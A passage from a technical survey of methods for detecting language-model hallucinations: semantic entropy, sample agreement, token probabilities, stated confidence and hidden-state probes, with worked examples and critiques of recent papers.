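The two exceptions are the reward model on Math-Shepherd and PRMBench, where it kept less than the random score did. Less than 1% of the prefixes it kept contained errors, far below the permitted 5%. One possible explanation is that the thresholds on these datasets, which came in steps of 0.01, were too coarse for the reward model's scores.

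On PRM800K, a score based only on surface features had an AUROC of 0.992, and filtering with it kept 89% of the steps. The score probably depends on quirks of the dataset, much as answer length does on HaluEval, so this result may not carry over to other solutions.

The GSM8K results also show that a better AUROC can come with shorter prefixes. Adding the other features to the reward model raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.881, but the share of steps kept fell from 82% to 63%. CROP stops at the first high-risk step, so a false alarm near the start makes it discard the rest of the solution, while AUROC penalizes a false alarm equally wherever it occurs. Cheung and colleagues also prove that two scores with equal AUROC can give prefixes of different lengths, though their example depends on allowing only two thresholds.

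### What a certified prefix is worth

The 5% error rate depends heavily on most solutions being correct. When an arithmetic or GSM8K solution did contain an error, the certified prefix included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on where the error occurred. For solutions with ten or more steps, the overall error rate was 9.7%. The overall error rate rose to 14.8% when Cheung and colleagues trained and calibrated on arithmetic and then tested on GSM8K.

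Keeping a prefix is only a modest improvement on accepting or rejecting whole solutions. With the same scores and a 5% target, CROP kept 97.2% of arithmetic steps and 81.6% of GSM8K steps, while whole-solution abstention kept 95.8% and 77.9%, respectively. With a 2.5% target on GSM8K, the two methods showed no reliable difference.

A prefix can also give another model a starting point for repairing the solution. Cheung and colleagues tested this with four models on two datasets, comparing the prefix with the question alone, the full solution, and the full solution only if it passed a threshold. The prefix gave the most correct final answers in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, beating the best alternative by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, and was about one point worse in the other three. On faulty solutions, a prefix that ended at or before the first error raised accuracy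 by nearly six points over the question alone, but one that included the error lowered it by 20 points.

Removing an error doesn't stop a model from making it again. In one problem, Becca has 12 more cards than Smendrick, who has 141. The original solution gave Becca 147, and CROP withheld that step. Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from the same family as the model that wrote the solution, was given the correct prefix and also answered 147. With only the question, it gave the right answer, 153.

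Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, attempt the repair during generation. Their system checks each new step against physical laws and the earlier steps, and rewrites any step that fails. It answered 50.1% of questions correctly on the physics benchmark PhyX, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. But a version without the dependency graph reached 53.1%, so the results are no evidence that the graph improved accuracy. The system also depends on an informative score, because it only rewrites the errors that its checks detect.

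## Predicting hallucinations from a model's outputs

Many of the filters so far used the frequency score. Several related scores also need only a model's outputs, meaning its words and sometimes their probabilities. The best known is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find confabulations, their word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C, and then name G12D when asked again.

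### Entropy over meanings

The method has four steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" matches "The capital of France is Paris". A language model judges entailment, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
3. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, use each group's share of the ten answers instead.
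4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's probability.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when Marie Curie moved to Paris, and it answers 1891 seven times, 1892 twice and 1889 once. With these shares as probabilities, the entropy over years is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80. If the model phrased all ten answers differently, the entropy over exact wordings could reach 2.30.

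| How ten answers split | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the split in the example, even though its most common answer has less support. Entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the model shows the user 1891 or 1889. The frequency score would rate these two answers very differently.

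The grouping can also be wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The entailment check put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the date, so the method flagged a correct answer.

### Results in 2024 and since

Farquhar and colleagues tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google queries and arithmetic. They withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them. They used the score to predict whether a separate answer, sampled at low temperature, would disagree with the dataset's reference answer.

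Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the thirty combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. In the earlier example of ten-claim answers, filtering with a claim score whose AUROC is 0.790 would keep just under a third of true claims, compared with 18% for a score with an AUROC of 0.691.

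These labels cover all wrong answers, including mistakes the model makes every time, so the AUROC for confabulations alone is probably higher, as Farquhar and colleagues note. But a filter has to remove both confabulations and consistent mistakes.

Later tests have mostly given lower figures. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models, including Qwen3-8B, on four question sets. Semantic entropy based on group shares had an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the number of samples. Counting the groups gave 0.68 to 0.71. A second implementation of entropy over group shares reached 0.67 to 0.70, so implementation details seem to matter about as much as the choice of score.

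The result also depends heavily on the task. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama-3.2-1B on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, where the model got nearly every question wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59 for Llama-2-13B-Chat on four tasks. On two of these, the number of tokens in the answer predicted hallucinations far better, at 0.75 and 0.87, compared with 0.48 and 0.51 for semantic entropy.

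Semantic entropy is therefore a useful baseline for short factual questions, but it can't be expected to score 0.79 elsewhere. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on those.

### Estimating the answers that didn't appear

Ten sampled answers can miss meanings that would turn up in a hundred. The Good–Turing method, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, can correct for this. If one of ten answers has a meaning that appears only once, the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is about 1/10. When N answers fall into K groups, and n₁ of those groups contain a single answer, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) estimates the true number of meanings as KN/(N − n₁). For the split of seven, two and one, this is 30/9, or about 3.3 instead of 3.

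Pan and colleagues combined a refined version of this estimate with a measure of how similar the answers are. With five samples per question, their method reduced the average error in the number of meanings from 4.2 to 2.9, using 100 samples as the reference. Its AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for uncorrected entropy. With ten samples, it still counted meanings more accurately, but its AUROC was about 0.01 lower than that of uncorrected entropy.

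### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product falls as answers get longer, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes the effect. These scores require no extra samples, but some commercial models don't provide access to token probabilities.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.62 in one test of Llama-3.2-1B. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) reports that an entropy computed from only the highest probabilities among several sampled answers outperformed earlier methods. Token probabilities can also score individual claims, and MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* describes a system that uses them to highlight doubtful ones.

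A low probability may mean only that the model could have phrased the same fact in many ways, so this score flags some correct answers as hallucinations. It also misses false answers that the model writes with high probability. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) warns that token probabilities greatly understate uncertainty in such cases.

### Agreement between samples

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, compares an answer with several new answers to the same prompt. It treats the parts that the new answers don't support as likely hallucinations. The frequency score works similarly, and its results on GPT-4's biographies suggested an AUROC of about 0.78.

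Some versions compare only words. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word occurs in the samples and the answer together, adds one to every count, and treats rare words as suspicious. Suppose these texts contain 1,000 words, 200 of them distinct. A date that occurs eleven times gets a probability of 12/1,200, or 1%, while a date that appears once, in the answer, gets 2/1,200, or 0.17%. The calculation takes little compute, but an unusual word in a true sentence looks just as suspicious as an invented date.

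Agreement between answers can also serve as a conformal score without truth labels. In *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn each answer into an embedding and measure how closely it aligns with the others. If answers with the same meaning had identical embeddings and answers with different meanings had unrelated ones, answers in the groups of seven, two and one would get atypicality scores of 0.16, 0.55 and 0.68. Unlike semantic entropy, this method gives each answer its own score.

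The basic guarantee is that a new answer falls within the calibrated range of typical answers with probability at least 1 − α. It doesn't cover whether the answer is true, since a false answer that the model gives every time is also typical. A second procedure by Pang and colleagues uses reference answers during calibration to ensure that filtering improves a chosen measure of quality. Their experiments mixed deliberately noisy answers into the samples, and these should be easier to detect by disagreement between samples than ordinary mistakes.

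### Confidence stated in words

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is, as Mohri and Hashimoto did for their self-evaluation score. In a similar method, P(True), the model sees several of its own answers and is asked whether the main one is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. It seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may have narrowed since then.

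Training can improve a model's stated confidence, but perhaps not in the way filtering requires. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The predictions followed the models' accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other domains they followed how strongly each model favoured one option, whether or not that option was correct.

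A model trained this way on geography might therefore learn which of its geography answers tend to be wrong. On chemistry, its stated confidence would contain much the same information as repeated sampling, but with less computation. Yax and colleagues conclude that such training may not teach models to detect their confident errors in general.

### The University of Miami method

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) combine token probabilities with semantic entropy. They argue that an answer's probability is itself uncertain, because a small change to the model could alter it. Their method estimates this uncertainty with mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer.

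The method first samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. It then treats the distribution of the answers' probabilities as a quantum wave function and builds a matrix, called a Hamiltonian, that has this wave function as one of its stable states. Changing the matrix slightly shifts these states, and a large shift marks a probability as unstable. The method moves every probability toward 0.5, the unstable ones furthest.

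Finally, it computes a different entropy over the groups, the quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln Σ p². The split of seven, two and one gives −ln(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.62. An even split between two answers gives 0.69, so this entropy reverses the order in the table above.

The 116 experiments covered eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, four question sets, and three levels of numerical precision. The abstract claims consistent improvements in AUROC over earlier scores, but captions in the appendix describe the results as on par or better. The paper reports its gains as plots and win rates (how often one method beat another), without an average gain in AUROC. A method could win most comparisons by a fraction of a point, so win rates don't show how much more text a filter could keep.

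The paper's worked example doesn't make the benefit any clearer. When asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States, a model answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and gave five other countries once each. In the paper's own figures, the adjustment lowers the probability of Saudi Arabia from 0.888 to 0.859, although the paper says it raises it. The reported entropy falls from 0.22 to 0.13 only because the first figure is an ordinary semantic entropy and the second is a Rényi entropy. If the Rényi formula is used for both, the adjustment raises the entropy from 0.10 to 0.13.

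Press reports in October 2026 said that, as part of the method, the team also estimates the probability of answers that the model could have given but didn't (for example, Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»*, roughly "Scientists have developed a method that could teach AI to say 'I don't know'"). The paper with the 116 experiments doesn't include this step, so the reports may be mixing in later work.

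### Mistakes that every sample repeats

If all ten samples contain the same mistake, they form one group with a probability of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero. The Miami adjustment can't change this, because a single group still has a probability of 1 after rescaling. No meaning appears only once, so the Good–Turing correction estimates that none are missing. Token probabilities and stated confidence can also be high.

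Entropy can miss a mistake even when the model's answers vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word has one D. Answers that fall into two groups have an entropy of at most 0.69, so this question would look safer than the one about Curie, where seven answers in ten were right.

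Other mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the same model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Kalai and colleagues explain such mistakes by relating the task of writing true statements to the apparently easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random from the set E of all plausible errors. The language model serves as the judge, and a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. For a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large body of text, they prove that

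error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model misjudges 10% of the birthday statements and δ is 0.01, at least 18.7% of the birthdays it writes must be wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training data. By the same Good–Turing reasoning as before, the share of facts that appear exactly once in that data estimates how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data contains no errors.

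A model could still avoid hallucinating by always answering "I don't know", although it would be a poor model of its training text. The bound also doesn't limit detectors in general, because the judge in the proof uses only the model's own probabilities with one fixed cutoff. Another detector could look up the birthday.

The inequality also implies only that poor judging means many written errors. A model can write many errors even if its probabilities contain information about truth. Good judging doesn't guarantee good detection either, because the test uses random errors, while a filter has to catch errors that were probable enough under the model to be written.

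According to the theory, sampling should detect hallucinations fairly well when the facts have no pattern. If a model guesses birthdays evenly across the year, ten guesses will all differ about 88% of the time, giving the highest possible entropy. Sampling should work much less well for misconceptions that are common in the training data, because the model may have learned them as firmly as facts.

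Later training may make guesses harder to recognise. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports that on OpenAI's SimpleQA test, o4-mini appeared more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

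According to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a follow-up study in *Nature* proposes open rubrics, in which the model is given the scoring rules for its answer. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Models trained on such tests might express uncertainty more often, which would make their stated confidence more informative but wouldn't help with mistakes they make with high confidence.

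Catching those requires information beyond one model's uncertainty about its own answer. MIT News describes a measure called total uncertainty, which adds that uncertainty to an estimate of how far the model is from an ideal one. In tests on ten tasks, the sum identified unreliable answers better than either part alone.

### From short answers to claims in long ones

An AUROC from short question answering measures how well a score separates questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. A claim filter also has to separate true from false claims within one answer, often about the same person. A score that mainly detects obscure subjects could do well on the first task and poorly on the second.

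Long answers also need extra steps. If a model writes a biography twice, it may cover the person's family the first time and career the second, which doesn't show that either version is false. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They computed the semantic entropy of each question's new answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the claim's questions. With two questions per claim, a biography of 35 claims would need 210 new answers, whereas the frequency score needs five.

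On 150 hand-labelled claims about 21 people, this score had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the system rejected fewer than 20% of the claims, the remaining ones were also more accurate than with P(True). Above 20%, P(True) was slightly better, and a strict filter often has to delete much more than that. The sample is also too small to measure the part of the ROC curve that such a filter uses. If a third of the 150 claims were false, 5% of the false ones would be two or three claims.

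The same study that found values between 0.48 and 0.59 also tested semantic entropy on LongWiki, a benchmark that asks for long answers. The AUROC with Llama-2-13B-Chat was 0.58, which is close to chance and well below the 0.78 to 0.81 that Farquhar and colleagues found across model families on short questions.

Mistakes that a model repeats across samples hurt a filter more than they lower the AUROC. If all samples agree on 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the score can't separate true from false among the rest, the AUROC is 0.80. In the example of ten-claim answers, a 90% guarantee allows only 5.2% of false claims to pass, but 20% of them tie for the best score. The filter therefore has to discard about three quarters of the unanimous claims at random, which leaves 21% of all true claims. With normally distributed scores and the same AUROC, it would keep 33%. Drawing more samples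 wouldn't help, because the model would repeat the same mistakes in those too.

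## Predicting hallucinations from a model's hidden states

Comparing samples can't expose a mistake that a model repeats in every sample. But some of the intermediate numbers a model computes, called hidden states, may differ between true and false claims. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether a claim is false.

### Training a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state, which depends on that token and all the earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Training a probe takes four steps.

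1. Collect answers from the model and label each answer, or each claim in it, as true or false.
2. Pick a layer and a token, such as the last token of the answer, and save the hidden state there.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
4. Try other layers and tokens, and keep the combination that works best on answers held out from training.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression:

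p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The hidden state is h, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the claim is false. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the sum of −ln p over the false claims and −ln(1 − p) over the true ones.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with weights (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and b = −1.5. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.0, adding b gives 0.5, and p = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. A claim filter would use 1 − p as its score, so that higher numbers indicate truth. This calculation takes almost no compute, while the frequency score requires the model to generate five more answers.

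A linear probe trained on fewer labelled answers than there are numbers in the hidden state can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. So only its performance on new answers is evidence that the hidden states contain information about truth.

### Which token to use

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states from sentences labelled true or false. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025), the classifier did much better than methods based on probabilities.

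In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided the expense of labelling by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of truth. They computed the semantic entropy for each question, classed it as high or low, and trained a logistic regression to predict that class from a single hidden state. The finished probe therefore needs no extra samples.

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on truth labels. On new datasets, they outperformed the truth-label probes by 2 to 11 AUROC points on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They didn't match semantic entropy itself, and they inherit its main weakness, because questions on which the model repeats the same mistake count as low entropy in training.

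Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it uses. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", earlier probes would typically use the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues used the tokens of "Hartford", which another language model picked out. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the end of the answer, and 0.85 at the end of "Hartford" or its equivalent. On mathematics the three figures were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. Middle and later layers usually worked best. The method in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) learns which tokens to use while the detector is being trained.

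This is awkward for claim filters because most of them have a language model rewrite the answer as separate claims, which no longer correspond to the tokens that the answering model produced.

### False names and dates in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* by scoring entities instead of claims. Names, dates, places and citations occupy specific tokens in the text, so a probe can score them as the model writes.

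They collected long answers to prompts about general topics, famous people, court cases and academic references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, found the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. The last two labels counted as hallucinations.

These labels contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of fifty. In Wikipedia-based passages with inserted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If one entity in five were false and these rates held in ordinary answers, about 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would in fact be correct.

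The linear probe applies the logistic formula at a layer 95% of the way through the model. A second probe also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers below, which change the hidden states so that false entities are easier to separate from true ones. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". The later stages of training focus on that highest score.

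The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the detector's recall on hallucinated entities when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
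| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The training data included no medical prompts from HealthBench and no mathematics. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe compared less well with other methods outside long answers. On trivia, the plain entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.94 and the probe 0.92, and on MATH, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the probe.

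Recall at a 10% false positive rate is measured near the opposite end of the ROC curve from where a claim filter operates. At that setting, the LoRA probe would keep 90% of supported entities in long factual answers but let through 28% of hallucinated ones. In the earlier example of ten-claim answers, a filter can let through only 5.2% of false claims. If the scores for true and false claims were normally distributed with equal spread, the LoRA probe's AUROC implies that it would keep about 59% of true claims at that limit, compared with 48% for the linear probe and 20% for semantic entropy. That would be a large improvement, provided the probes distinguish true from false claims as well as they distinguish supported from hallucinated entities.

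Entity-level results may not carry over completely to claims, because many errors lie in the relation between real things. The answer about Marie Curie mentions Paris and uranium, which are both real, but it is wrong about what she did in Paris and with uranium. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase when it couldn't attribute an error to a single entity.

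Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but probes trained on them are worse at detecting hallucinations in long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

### Nonlinear probes

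*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network. Such a probe can learn that two numbers in a hidden state indicate an error only when both are high, which a weighted sum can't express. With the same kind of entity labels and the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the neural probe raised the AUROC on long factual answers from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. On TriviaQA, recall at that rate rose from 17% to 69%. The linear probe had the higher AUROC on HealthBench.

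These figures aren't comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues, because Liang and Wang score individual tokens. If the negatives include ordinary words outside any name or date, most of them are easy to recognise. For example, suppose four in five negatives are such words, and the probe ranks a hallucinated token above them 99% of the time but above tokens from supported entities only 80% of the time. The overall AUROC is then 0.95. The paper's accuracy figures are also identical to its AUROCs in every row, which is almost certainly an error. Its baselines were perplexity and token entropy, with AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.51, and it doesn't compare the probe with semantic entropy.

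### Predicting risk before the first word

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, predict hallucinations using only the hidden states of the prompt. There is no answer yet to label true or false, so they train a probe to predict how often the model would be wrong. They sample ten answers to each question and use the share of wrong ones as the target.

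In the earlier example, the model correctly answered when Curie moved to Paris seven times in ten, so the target for that question would be 0.3. A label based only on the model's most likely answer would mark the question as correct. A question that the model gets wrong in the same way every time has a target of 1, so this probe, unlike a semantic entropy probe, can be trained to flag repeated mistakes.

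The probe also learns how much weight to give each prompt token, instead of averaging them equally. Across five models with up to nine billion parameters and three question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. The best probes that were also given the answer averaged 4.6 points higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, 0.5 higher on Natural Questions, and 6.5 higher on HotpotQA. Training on error rates usually helped, but it did not change the scores for two models on HotpotQA.

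A score computed from the prompt is the same for every claim in the answer, so a filter can't use it by itself to choose which claims to delete. It could still be a feature in the quantile regression of Cherian and colleagues, which would then set a higher threshold for riskier prompts.

### Other datasets and another language

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence that the probes found a general signal, because the lowest token score within the exact answer did about as well without any training. The probes rarely beat that score except between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. The probes' AUROCs are also slightly inflated because Orgad and colleagues count 0.4 as 0.6. They reason that a reversed signal is still a signal, but someone using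 the probe on new data wouldn't know to reverse it.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether a hallucination detector transfers between English and Arabic. The data were 772 questions from TruthfulQA, their Arabic translations, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. GPT-4o labelled the answers of six models. The detector uses token probabilities and measures of how much hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, rather than raw hidden states. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

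| Training data | Test data | After transfer | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| English TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | English TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.72 |

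Changing only the language lowered AUROC by 12 to 13 points on average, but the loss varied widely between models. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, a detector trained in English had an AUROC of 0.43 on Arabic, compared with 0.79 for one trained in Arabic. For Phi-4-mini, both detectors had an AUROC of 0.78. The paper nevertheless describes the loss as consistent across all models.

The apparent gain from Arabic TruthfulQA to HalluScore is weak evidence, because the models answered almost every HalluScore question wrong. For Phi-4-mini, the detector's F1 score was 97.77% on the 206 HalluScore test questions, with no variation between runs. A detector that flagged every answer would get exactly this score if nine of the answers were correct. The AUROC for Phi-4-mini on HalluScore therefore seems to depend on how the detector ranked those nine correct answers.

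With Silma's 0.43, a filter recalibrated on Arabic answers would have to delete nearly everything.

### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced threshold?

Probes sometimes separate right from wrong answers when the model's replies don't. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode more about truth than they express. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked how much of that information is already in the model's output probabilities.

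In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, received 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

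Villuri and colleagues then looked at the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO", which they call the margin, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, and it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Moving the cutoff to a value estimated from other arguments raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it brought the average margin close to zero.

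A misplaced cutoff doesn't matter in a conformal filter, because the filter sets its own threshold. The filter could use the margin directly as its score, much as Cherian and colleagues use log-probability.

The probe's remaining advantage over the margin shrinks as models get larger. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scores 0.989 and the margin 0.980. Villuri and colleagues call this difference thin, but in the ten-claim example with normally distributed scores, the probe would keep 95% of true claims and the margin 90%. For the smallest model, the probe would keep 82% and the margin 53%.

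The probe relied partly on cues other than whether a conclusion followed from the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, its AUROC was still 0.817, presumably because the altered conclusions looked less plausible. The premises mattered more when the altered conclusions swapped two roles but used the same words. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

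They also had the models write conclusions instead of judging them. For the four-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted errors better than the hidden states did, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97 against 0.82 to 0.84. Many of the wrong answers were fragments.

All of this comes from synthetic tasks and models with at most eight billion parameters. The gap between internal and output-based scores looks bigger on factual questions. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct whether its trivia answer was true and used the probability as a score, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the probe. Villuri and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 study by Zorik Gekhman and others that found a 40% relative gap on factual questions.

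### Truth, familiarity or difficulty

A probe's score might track whether a claim is true, how familiar its subject is from the training data, or how hard the question is. These are hard to tell apart in most test data, because models make more mistakes on obscure subjects and hard questions. In a claim filter, a score that tracked difficulty would be about the same for every claim in an answer, so the filter could only keep or delete the whole answer. A score that tracked familiarity would delete obscure facts and keep popular misconceptions.

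Question difficulty accounts for some of the probes' success. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probes have no access to an answer, yet on Natural Questions they do almost as well as probes with access to one. Kossen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a biomedical dataset with many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible. Their probe probably reached a high AUROC for predicting entropy just by recognising such questions. Villuri and colleagues transferred hidden-state probes to new problems and compared predictions made before the model had written anything. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every transferred probe.

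Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Orgad and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question and picked the one their probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories of question. All thirty answers respond to the same question, so its difficulty can't help choose among them.

Familiarity is a more serious alternative explanation in long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues cite work that found directions in hidden states that correspond to whether a model knows an entity, and showed that these affect whether it answers. Their own labels could also favor a measure of familiarity, because they count a real person with no trace on the web as a hallucination. Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues claim in the title of a 2026 paper that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". That paper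 is listed in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026).

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise different patterns across the thirty answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time. This suggests that hidden states show uncertainty much more clearly than confident error, so probes may be weakest on the mistakes that sampling also misses. However, the experiment didn't directly test whether probes can tell repeated mistakes from facts.

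The best evidence that hidden states encode something closer to truth is the role-swap test, where familiar words can't give the answer away. However, the test concerns logic, and a model can work out whether a conclusion follows from the premises it is given but can't work out a person's birthday that way. For biographies, a mixture of familiarity and difficulty seems the likelier explanation. Computing AUROC only between true and false claims in the same answer would help to settle this, because it would remove differences between questions.

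### Why a detector needs false examples

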